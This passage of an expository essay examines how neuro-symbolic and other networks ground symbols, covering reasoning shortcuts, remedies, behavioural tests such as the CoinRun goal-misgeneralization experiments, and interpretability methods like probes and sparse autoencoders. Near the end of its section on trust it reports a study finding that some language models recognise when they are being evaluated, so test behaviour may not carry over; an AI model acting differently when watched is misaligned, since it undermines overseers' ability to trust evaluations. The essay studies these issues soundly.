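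Takemura and colleagues (2026) ask the simpler question of whether a task has any shortcuts. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, their procedure uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming suited to hard search problems. The procedure is sound, meaning that if it certifies a task, the rules and data determine a unique grounding. They also identified a property that every shortcut-free task must have: swapping two values of a symbol never turns one valid grounding into another. XOR lacks this property because flipping its input bits gives another valid grounding.

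Passing the test isn't enough, though. Suppose a network reads two dials, each pointing to 0, 1 or 2, and the answer is the number of steps round the circle from the second dial's position to the first's. Swapping any two positions changes some answers, but if the network reads both dials one step too far round, all the answers stay the same.

Both checks require the designers to state which combinations of facts occur in the training images, and the designers may not know this if nobody has annotated the images.

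### Removing the shortcuts that remain

If a task does have shortcuts, designers can change the rules, the data, the training objective or the extractor. The earlier example with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, is small enough to show what some of these changes achieve. Sixty readings of the digits fit the two answers. The table gives the number that remain after each addition, assuming that the network reads each image separately:

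| What the designers add | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| A requirement that the symbols suffice to redraw the images | 36 |
| Which digit in each pair is larger | 15 |
| A label for the image of a 4 | 6 |
| The product of each pair | 4 |
| The product and which digit is larger | 1 |
| Labels for the images of a 2 and a 4 | 1 |

Addition and multiplication give the same result in either order, so the network can still exchange the 2 with the 3, or the 4 with the 5. The overview is therefore not quite right that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading for these two pairs.

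Asking for the product or the larger digit is an example of multi-task learning, which enriches the rules by adding questions about the same symbols. It needs an extra answer for every training example, and there is no general method for finding a set of tasks that removes every shortcut. Designers can also add a rule directly, such as one that a red light and a green light never appear together. An extractor that has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" will break this rule when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, because it will report both lights. Adding a rule takes little effort, but this one works only if something else keeps "green light" tied to actual green lights. Otherwise, a flexible enough extractor could satisfy the rule by turning that symbol off in such scenes. For some tasks, such as addition, designers cannot add a rule without changing the task.

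Reconstruction adds a second network that must redraw the input from the symbols. This excludes any reading that gives two different digits the same name, since the second network would lack the information to draw the right one. It doesn't exclude readings that only swap the digits' names. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to a street scene, where redrawing a pedestrian requires separating them from the background.

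Other methods that need no annotations are cheaper but are not guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts. Entropy maximisation encourages the network to use all the symbols. Contrastive learning encourages it to give the same symbols to slightly altered copies of an image, which can introduce errors, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Combining methods can help, but some conflict. For example, smoothing keeps the network from assigning a probability close to 1 to any symbol, whereas training on annotations pushes the probability of the annotated symbol towards 1.

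Annotating the symbols is the most direct way to prevent shortcuts. According to the overview, this prevented all shortcuts on digit, pattern and simple scene tasks, but not on the dashcam images of BDD-OIA. Of the ten methods the overview lists, researchers have tried four on BDD-OIA, and none prevented every shortcut.

### One labelled example per symbol

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried to get the benefit of annotation from very few labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. The average position of the labelled examples of a concept is its prototype. The closer a new image lands to a prototype, the more probable the network considers that concept:

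p(c | x) = exp(−d(x, c)²) / Σ exp(−d(x, c′)²), summed over every concept c′

where *d*(*x*, *c*) is the distance between the image *x* and the prototype of *c*. Training still rewards answers that fit the rules. But because the probabilities depend on distances, each adjustment also takes into account which labelled examples the image resembles. In an ordinary network, adjustments for unlabelled images depend only on the rules, and any reading that satisfies the rules will do.

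The first test was MNIST-EvenOdd, the digit sums with incomplete training data. The researchers labelled one image of each digit, ten in total. These are the F1 scores for the symbols, out of 100:

| Method | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy maximisation | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Annotation of every 4 and every 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
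| Those three together | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Pretraining on the ten images and over 150 altered copies | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| Prototypes from the ten images | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Ten labels therefore helped more than annotating every 4 and 9 in the training data did on its own. Pretraining and prototypes used the same ten labelled images, so on digits, much of the improvement must come from how prototypes use the labels.

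In a second task, Kand-Logic, the networks had to recognise patterns of coloured shapes. With nine labelled images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 25 to 94. Pretraining raised it to 91, so the labels themselves account for nearly all the improvement here. DeepProbLog with prototypes scored only 65 when one concept had no labelled image, and 42 when two had none.

The results on real driving images were much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 dashcam images for all 21 symbols. DeepProbLog's symbol score rose from 8 to 16 with the prototypes, with a standard deviation of 15 points. DeepProbLog scored much higher on the same dataset in Marconato and colleagues' experiments, so the two groups probably set up or scored the task differently. The prototypes did make the network much less likely to merge different combinations of facts into one. They also kept its symbols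 from getting worse as the researchers added more images without symbol labels, which happened with ordinary DeepProbLog.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled example per concept removes as many shortcuts as annotating every instance, but they assume that the network already places all images of a concept nearest to the same prototype. If it does, the labels only have to name the concepts. For example, the network must place an image of a person on crutches at night nearer to the "pedestrian" prototype than to any other. The proof therefore assumes most of what robust grounding requires.

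### Where the guarantees lapse

Bortolotti and colleagues' theorem guarantees correct symbols only for the kind of images that the training data could contain. If those images all show dry roads in daylight, the guarantee doesn't cover snowy roads, even if the task has no shortcuts and the network scores perfectly. The theorem therefore guarantees correct grounding, but not the robustness that Wentworth asked for.

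Guarantees about grounding can sometimes extend to unseen combinations of familiar facts. For example, a network that classifies each digit separately will classify a 7 the same way whatever digit is next to it, so a guarantee can cover pairs that never occurred in training. This may not hold if the network processes the whole scene at once.

Annotation has the same gap, since labels don't determine what a flexible extractor does with combinations of concepts that the annotators never saw. To close it by annotation alone, BDD-OIA's annotators would need examples of all 2,097,152 combinations. Developers can reduce the number of labels needed by requesting them only where the system is uncertain, if its uncertainty is informative. But even a full set of labels is consistent with any other property that exactly the same images share.

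Training on dashcam images also falls far short of the perfect score that the theorem assumes. Wang and colleagues' bound allows for mistakes and finite data, but only if one network processes each part of the input separately. Nobody has yet combined the two theories.

The designers must also know the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues mainly studied systems that learn the rules along with the symbols, where much more can go wrong. In one of their examples, a system has to say whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0), and the training pairs never have an even digit followed by an odd one. The system can reduce each even digit to 0 and each odd digit to 1, then learn the rule "first minus second", which gives the right answer for every training pair. Shown a 2 and then a 3, it gives −1, which isn't a possible answer.

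A version of the theorem also holds for these systems, but remedies that work with fixed rules often failed in the experiments. According to the overview, annotation can make the symbols accurate but leave the rules wrong. Wang and colleagues' strict condition for unknown rules requires that, whenever the network might confuse two values, every rule the system could learn gives some wrong answer that exposes the confusion. Even meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success.

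The symbols in such a system also start without names. Bortolotti and colleagues count it as a success if each symbol matches a single fact, in any order, so someone has to compare the symbols with annotated images afterwards to find out which fact each one matches. Handwritten rules fix the names in advance only if they treat the symbols differently, and the driving rule doesn't.

### Knowing a network because one built it

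Suppose that a designer trains a network on the sum of two digits, has it read each digit separately, and relies on Wang and colleagues' theorem. She knows some of the network's internal structure because she built it. The same function reads both images, and nothing from the left image can reach the symbol for the right one. But she hasn't looked at any of the weights, so she has neither inspected the network nor reverse engineered it. Her confidence in the grounding therefore counts against Reading 2, as the imaginary builder's did, though here the theorem is real and the task is small.

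Wentworth might reply that the designer's knowledge of the design is the kind he had in mind, since she chose the structure that carries each symbol. But from the design alone she knows only which images a symbol can respond to, not what it stands for. Of two identically wired networks, one could be trained on the XOR of two bits and the other on their sum. Only the network trained on sums is sure not to swap 0 and 1. The designer's confidence in that network comes from the wiring, the rule, the training results and a proof. If all of that counts as interpretability, so does everything Krueger calls engineering, and he and Wentworth have nothing left to disagree about.

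Some guarantees depend on conditions that developers may need to check by inspecting the network. The prototype theorem, for example, holds only if the network maps images of the same concept near the same prototype, which the design doesn't ensure. Developers can test for this by examining the network's activations to measure where images fall in its internal space. Otherwise, they have to test the symbols on annotated images.

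One commenter on Krueger's follow-up thought that large systems would always need inspection. Even a well-commented program can contain bugs and interactions that its engineers never intended, so they would still need something like the skill of reverse engineering before deploying a powerful "well-founded" system. Krueger agreed that they should test the system but found the idea of this skill vague. He thought the main obstacle was that people may be unable to understand an explanation of something so complex, and he saw no reason to think that reverse engineering would overcome this more easily than engineering.

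The shortcut theorems partly avoid this obstacle. The designer of the digit network needs to understand addition and the wiring, but not how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9. This works because the task is easy to describe. A driving system's designers would have to describe traffic rules, street scenes and the training data just as exactly.

### Large pretrained networks

Wang and colleagues' theorem can apply to large networks. It requires that the range of functions a network can learn has finite complexity, and a wider range only increases the number of examples needed. A very large image model that read one digit at a time would qualify. But the theorem also requires a task that divides into similar parts, and most uses of large models don't divide this way.

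Pretraining might help in another way. The overview suggests that it acts as a mixture of annotation and multi-task learning, because a model probably can't match huge numbers of captions to images without separating elementary concepts such as colours and shapes. This is plausible but unproven. Stein and colleagues (2025) found what they call symbol hallucinations in language models. When prompted to solve a task by producing concepts and a program that uses them, the models could reach high accuracy with poorly grounded concepts. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, although the ambiguity doesn't come from a fixed set of rules.

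A few researchers have tried to prove that the concepts in a model's internal representations are identifiable. According to the overview, which cites Rajendran et al. (2024), Zheng et al. (2025) and Liu et al. (2025), some of this work covers foundation models. It is still unclear how these results relate to shortcuts when their guarantees don't apply, and whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. The existing theory describes systems with a separate extractor and inference layer, so researchers will probably have to extend it to answer the second question.

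## Securing confidence through tests of behaviour

Krueger's second alternative to interpretability was empirical work. A tester runs the trained network on chosen inputs and compares its symbols or actions with the facts. She doesn't need to know how training produced them or examine the network's internals. A theorem about training, by contrast, can justify trust in a symbol before the system has done anything, but only if the theorem's assumptions hold. Krueger didn't say which tests he had in mind, but if any of them can justify enough confidence in a large network, Reading 4 is false.

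### Grounding as a practical matter

Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, argued that symbol grounding is a practical problem that algorithms have to solve to some extent, not an abstract philosophical one. He imagines an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The book is almost useless until someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English, which makes the whole book readable. The short text is enough because the encyclopaedia's author had already connected the words to the world that English speakers live in. If the book contained random marks, the translation would have to supply all the information. Similarly, a few labelled images can reveal what a network's symbols mean if the symbols already follow real distinctions.

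Armstrong then states when one agent, B, would consider a symbol of another agent, A, to be perfectly grounded. B works with its own interpretation of A's symbol, written f\*_BA. The symbol is perfectly grounded for B if B has a concept of its own, f_B, such that for every history h_B,

Q_B(f\*_BA = n | h_B, g_B) = Q_B(f_B = n | h_B, g_B)

Here Q_B is the probability that B assigns, h_B is the record of B's inputs and outputs, g_B is the function that connects B's concepts to that record, and n is a possible value of the symbol.

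Suppose A is a pedestrian detector and B is an engineer. If B sees a blurred image and thinks it 70% likely to show a pedestrian, the condition requires her to think it 70% likely that A's "pedestrian" symbol is on. If she then learns that the symbol is on, she must become certain that there is a pedestrian, whatever she saw herself. Armstrong considers this far too strong, because B would always have to trust A's estimate over her own. If the symbol stands for the number of people in a room, B should trust A when only A is in the room, but not when only B is. Even inside the room, a convincing humanoid robot in poor light might fool A. Armstrong concludes that working out another agent's grounding is "a messy empirical process". B should ask what A's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, rather than whether they are well grounded.

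The criterion refers only to B's beliefs, so it describes complete confidence in a symbol, which B could also have on bad evidence. It doesn't require B to be right about A's internals. In Armstrong's example, A feels fear and disgust together only when it gets cold. B might treat the combination as a single feature, "cold", and use it to predict the temperature correctly, although A has no such feature.

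Relations between symbols are also evidence of their meaning. Suppose a foreign speaker's "gavagai" means either rabbit or cooked meal, and "snark" means fur. If the speaker nearly always expects snark where there is gavagai, "gavagai" probably means rabbit. Engineers can use the same kind of evidence without annotating any images. For example, a "pedestrian" symbol that is almost never active at the same time as a reliable "green light" symbol is probably responding to red lights. This evidence has limits. Someone who has seen only white rabbits might use "gavagai" for all rabbits or only for white ones, and nobody could tell which until a brown one appeared.

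### Tests that separate rival groundings

A test can distinguish two groundings only if they give different results on it. Since swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" doesn't change the stop-or-go answers, testers have to read the symbols, change the rules or change the setting to detect the swap.

Reading the symbols is very effective if the images are well chosen. A network that always answers stop or go correctly could ground the two symbols in 27 deterministic ways. An image with a pedestrian and no red light excludes 18 of them, because the network must turn on only the "pedestrian" symbol. An image with only a red light reduces the remaining nine to three, and an image with both leaves only the correct grounding. This calculation assumes that the network assigns the same symbols to all images that show the same facts. A real network may recognise one pedestrian and miss another, so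 testers need many images of each kind.

Changing the rules exposes a wrong grounding through the system's actions, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* illustrates with its emergency rule. Because the rules are separate from the network, engineers can safely try new ones on recorded images. If they replace the driving rule with "stop only for pedestrians" and test all four kinds of scene, only four of the 27 groundings still give the right answers. All four apply "pedestrian" correctly, but three of them misreport whether there is a red light, and only when there is also a pedestrian. Checking "red light" would take another rule that depends on it.

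Testers need to change the setting if the rival meaning is outside the designers' list of symbols. To find out whether "pedestrian" means "upright object near the kerb", they need images of posts at the kerb and people in the middle of the road. But someone has to think of this possibility before collecting the images.

### Moving the coin

A well-known experiment, published before the exchange, shows how much a change of setting can reveal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues, including Krueger, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin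 at the right-hand end, and became good at the game.

The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They had no symbol named "coin", so this wasn't a neuro-symbolic system, but the ambiguity was similar because "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level.

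A score alone would have revealed less. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. This is weak evidence of partial success, because a crude baseline that chose only rightward moves got 55.50% by running into many coins on the way. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and holes. The researchers therefore watched it play, and saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

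The agents might also have been heading for the wall itself, so Langosco and colleagues let them pass through it. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent kept going right. The part of the network that estimates future reward, called the critic, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different goal from the part that chooses actions. The researchers also made attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the critic's estimate. The maps suggested that the wall mattered more than the coin, but couldn't rule out that the coin mattered too. Comparing the estimates with and without a visible coin gave a clearer answer, since the coin made no discernible difference.

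Once the researchers knew what had confused the agents, they greatly improved the agents' behaviour by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. This is good evidence for Krueger's view that empirical work can find and correct a wrong meaning. But the researchers knew what to change because they had created the ambiguity themselves by fixing the coin's position, and developers of a driving system usually don't have that knowledge.

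### Tests of implicit world models

Some researchers have designed tests that depend less on guessing the particular mistake a network might make. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn in directions between places in Manhattan, without ever showing them a map. The predicted turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found a shortest route for 97% of new trips.

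Such scores can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet if each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore tested longer continuations in two ways. In the compression test, the network should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. In the distinction test, the two routes lead to different situations, and the network should find the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

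| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The detour percentages are the probability of a detour at each turn. The network trained on random routes had learned much more, but it still failed half of the compression test, and a map reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets. Linear probes that Vafa and colleagues trained to read the current intersection from the networks' activations succeeded more than 90% of the time. Probing, an interpretability method, was therefore as reassuring as the score on next turns, while tests of behaviour revealed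 the problem.

These tests require a complete set of rules for what is legal, which the real street map provided. Nobody has such rules for what pedestrians look like. Testers can still borrow the idea of compression, for example by checking that a detector gives the same symbols for two photographs of one scene taken from slightly different angles. This check needs no annotations, but a detector that is consistently wrong will pass it.

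Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network carries over to new tasks. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). Then they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have found this easy, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that described its predictions in five samples of solar systems, they found five different laws, including

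F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

where m₁ is one of the two masses. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions recovered the correct law each time.

The same researchers' work on the board game Othello offers a possible explanation. They took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them to reconstruct the board as well. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves, and reasoning shortcuts arise in a similar way.

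The failure on orbits is specific to particular networks. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces it to assumptions missing from the design. For example, the original network initially treated neighbouring positions as unrelated tokens. The paper also finds that the amount of past data the network can use at once controls which world model it learns. A behavioural test found the fault, and changes to training may fix it.

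An opponent can also search for failures automatically. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks to continue chess games. A network is sound if it makes a legal move after every legal sequence that allows one. Their strongest attacker examines the network's output probabilities and always chooses the legal move that makes an illegal reply most probable. The results for a network trained on 10 million random games show how much depends on the opponent:

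| Opponent's moves | Games in which the network made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The network's own preferred legal moves | 17.2% |
| Random legal moves | 67.3% |
| Legal moves chosen to provoke an error | 97.2% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. The attacker can find a failure nobody had guessed, but finding none doesn't prove that there are none. It also needs a way to check whether a reply is legal, which the rules of chess make easy. An attacker that alters street scenes needs a way to check whether each altered scene contains a pedestrian.

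### How much a clean record proves

If testers draw images at random, they can calculate how much confidence a clean record justifies. Suppose a detector misreads each image with probability p. The chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system's error rate were 0.1%, the chance of it completing 3,000 trials without an error would be about 5%. After 3,000 flawless trials, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 0.1%. For n flawless trials, this limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials. A car that meets 50 pedestrians a day and fails to detect 0.1% of them would miss one every 20 days on average.

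The limit for pedestrians may be much weaker than that for images. If only 30 of the 3,000 images contain a pedestrian, a perfect record is still compatible with missing almost 10% of pedestrians. Rare kinds of pedestrian may not appear at all. If one image in 10,000 shows a person on crutches, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 3,000 contains none, so a detector that misses every such person could easily pass.

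The calculation also applies only to the source of the test images. A flawless record in one city doesn't limit the error rate in another, just as the chess network's record against its own preferred moves didn't limit its failures against an attacker. The trials must also be independent, because thirty consecutive frames of one video provide little more evidence than one frame.

Covering all combinations of concepts is even harder. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and 3,000 images can cover at most 0.3% of them. Software testers often cover only the combinations of values for each pair of settings. Twenty concepts form 190 pairs with four combinations each, and in principle eight well-chosen images can cover all 760. Such a test is enough only if every mistake depends on at most two concepts. Evidence for this assumption about how the network works would have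 to come from its design, further tests or inspection.

### Scoring symbols and comparing networks

Developers can also score the symbols directly. This requires annotated images, but annotating a test set costs much less than annotating all the training data. The most informative record is a table comparing true concepts with reported ones. If a network has swapped pedestrians and red lights, each will appear under the other's name. If it has merged them, both will appear under one name and the other name will have no entries.

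It also matters whether the network is confident in its mistakes. The expected calibration error measures this by grouping predictions by their stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. A network that is 90% confident but right only half the time has a gap of 40 points. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) reports this error for sums of the digits 0 to 4, with training pairs that determine the meaning of only the digit 0. Three neuro-symbolic systems got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Their calibration error was 1 to 2% for sums and about 70% for digits, so their confidence in the sums did not reveal their errors on the digits.

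Comparing several networks can reveal such problems without any annotations. If training leaves a symbol's meaning open, different networks may settle on different meanings, and their disagreement will show which symbols to distrust. Networks trained in the ordinary way may all make the same choice, however. BEARS therefore trains concept extractors one after another and pushes them apart. Each new extractor p_t maximises

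L + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ average of p₁, ..., p_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

L is higher when the answers fit the training data better. KL measures how much the extractor's concept predictions differ from the average of all extractors so far, including itself. H measures the extractor's uncertainty, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the weights of the KL and H terms. The system then averages the extractors' predictions. If one extractor labels every pedestrian and red light "red light" and another labels them all "pedestrian", the averaged prediction is uncertain about which is present but still certain that the car must stop.

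| System | Calibration error on digits | With an ordinary ensemble | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69% | 64% | 37% |
| Semantic Loss | 71% | 64% | 38% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 70% | 69% | 36% |

BEARS was correctly uncertain about every digit except 0, the only one with a settled meaning. On the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, it reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error from 84% to 58%, which still leaves a lot of misplaced confidence. It typically needs five to ten extractors, and each one adds to the training time.

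Disagreement also tells developers which annotations to buy. On a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects that BEARS was most uncertain about, and more than 90% of the concepts were right after 50 requests. Random requests levelled off at around 75%. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy for CoinRun uses a similar idea. Their algorithm constructs two hypotheses about what earns the reward and shows a person an image typical of each. After the person had picked the right one, the agent trained on that hypothesis and collected 71.70% of the coins. (The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper comes from the company that owns it.)

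Agreement between training runs is harder to interpret. If each run is equally likely to learn either of two groundings, five runs will all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. Five agreeing runs are therefore evidence that training favours one grounding, but not that it favours the right one. If the wrong grounding is easier to learn and each run learns it 90% of the time, all five will agree on it 59% of the time. The CoinRun agents, for example, consistently ignored the coin across training runs with different random starts.

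### Trusting what nobody has looked inside

People rely on many things whose workings they don't understand, and several philosophers have argued that this reliance is often justified. *Grounds for Trust* (Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, 2018) defends it for computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Its view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Researchers can look for evidence of reliability by checking the program, comparing its results with measurements, and testing whether the results hold when they change the model. They can also draw on past successes and failures and on expert knowledge.

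None of this requires anyone to follow the calculation step by step. But the builders of a simulation usually start from equations they understand, and can use them to judge where the simulation will work. Developers of a trained network have no such equations, so they have to rely more on how the network has performed.

Alex London (2019) makes a similar argument from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood, but they had enough evidence that the drugs worked to use them. Medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so London thinks that insisting on explanations can lead people to prefer a plausible story to a well-tested treatment. An account of a network's internals is also a theory, and it could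 mislead engineers in the same way.

Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that learning about the world from a model depends less on how transparent the model is than on whether scientists have evidence linking it to the thing it is about. A network that classifies skin lesions can be informative because other research connects the appearance of lesions to disease. A network that supposedly detects sexual orientation from photographs of faces lacks such support, and a full description of its workings wouldn't provide it. Sullivan is concerned with scientific understanding, not with whether engineers can trust a symbol, but engineers also need this kind of evidence. However well they understand a network's computations, they still need evidence that the things it detects are pedestrians. Wentworth could agree, since he considers the connection to external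 things the hard part of interpretability. He and Krueger would then disagree only about where that evidence can come from.

Trust in other people may be the most familiar example of confidence based on behaviour. A driving examiner can tell what a candidate means by "pedestrian" after an hour or less on the road, without scanning her brain, because the examiner already knows a great deal about human beings. The candidate has human eyes and learned the word from people who use it as the examiner does. Armstrong adds that people model one another's minds and use shared words to form their own concepts, so their meanings converge, at least in typical situations. The examiner therefore has only a few differences to rule out. The same test of a network has to rule out far more, including meanings that no person would think of, so passing it is weaker evidence of shared meaning.

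The main reply to all these arguments is that reliability has to hold for the cases that matter. A detector can be right most of the time and still miss most people on crutches at night, so a driver on a dark road should judge it by its record on dark roads, not its overall average. Drug trials have the same limitation, since a trial on adults is poor evidence about newborn babies. London accepts this and recommends restricting such systems to the tasks on which developers have shown them to be accurate and reliable. If a machine reads digits on standard forms, testers can sample those tasks well and can become highly confident in it without inspecting the network. But they can't list all the important cases in advance for a car on public roads, and testing the rare ones takes an enormous number of trials. Needham and colleagues also found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are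 Being Evaluated* (2025) that some large language models can recognise when someone is testing them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also noted. Their good behaviour in a test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

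## What inspecting a network can and cannot show

If researchers could see what a network's internal states stand for, they might find a badly grounded symbol that behavioural tests missed, before it causes an accident. But inspection can be necessary for justified confidence in a network only if it can help justify that confidence, and inspection methods have a mixed record.

### Three ways to give an internal state a meaning

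When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which we can treat as a vector *h*. These numbers come without labels, so researchers usually label them using probes, causal interventions or sparse autoencoders.

To build a probe for "pedestrian", a researcher runs annotated images through the network, records *h* for each image, and trains a small classifier to predict the annotation from *h*. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

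p = σ(w · h + b)

Here p is the estimated probability of a pedestrian, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are parameters fitted in training. If the probe is accurate on new images, the activations contain information that separates images annotated "pedestrian" from the rest, and w gives a direction associated with the word. But the network may not use this information. A probe might detect the time of day from the activations of a car's network even if the time has no effect on the car's decisions. A complicated probe might even compute the property from raw information that the network merely passes along.

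A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations partway through the computation, often by adding a multiple of a direction v,

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run. If adding the "pedestrian" direction on an empty road makes the car stop, and removing it at a busy crossing makes the car drive on, the direction affects whether the car stops. A direction for upright objects near the kerb could pass the same test.

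A sparse autoencoder needs no annotations during training. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A common form of training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises using many features at once. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to image networks and matches a chosen patch of an image with other examples that have similar features. If the images that most strongly activate a feature all show pedestrians, a researcher will probably name it "pedestrian". But the strongest examples don't show whether the feature also responds weakly to posts, or stays at zero for someone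 on crutches.

The list of features also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features for a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete inventory of what the network uses.

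### The board inside a game-playing network

Some of the best-known evidence that these methods can find something real comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue lists of moves. The network received only the names of the squares, as 60 arbitrary tokens, and never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

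Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Two-layer probes misclassified only 1.7% when trained on the network's best layer, compared with at least 25% on the untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On 1,000 other positions, which no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

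Whether a probe had to be complicated turned out to depend on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which is again an XOR, and a linear probe can't compute one. Nanda and colleagues also changed a disc's owner by adding a vector to the network's activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

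They also found that the network's internal board didn't account for all of its move predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. When few squares are empty, it may use simpler rules as well as the board.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of artificial games, all seven made an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but 3% to 6% of their moves were illegal when they had to generate two in a row. The paper also reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", a method that learns a linear map from one model's activations to another's, without labels showing which activations correspond, and then measures how similar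 they are. A close match shows that the models organised the game in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that any of them represents the board correctly, since networks trained on the same data can share a mistake.

Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello networks often recovered only as much of the board as was needed for legal moves. This need not conflict with the results above. Their networks had trained on one million games rather than 20 million, and they tested what the networks carried over to a new task rather than what a probe could read. A network can contain usable information about the whole board and still use something cruder when it learns a new task.

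The Othello results show that training can produce an unnamed internal state that accurately tracks a hidden variable, even on boards unlike any in the training data. However, the only "world" in these experiments is the board, which the list of moves completely determines. A game with the same rules but different pieces would have produced the same lists and the same network. The experiments are about how tokens relate to one another, and the researchers' labels connect those relations to actual discs.

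### From words to pictures

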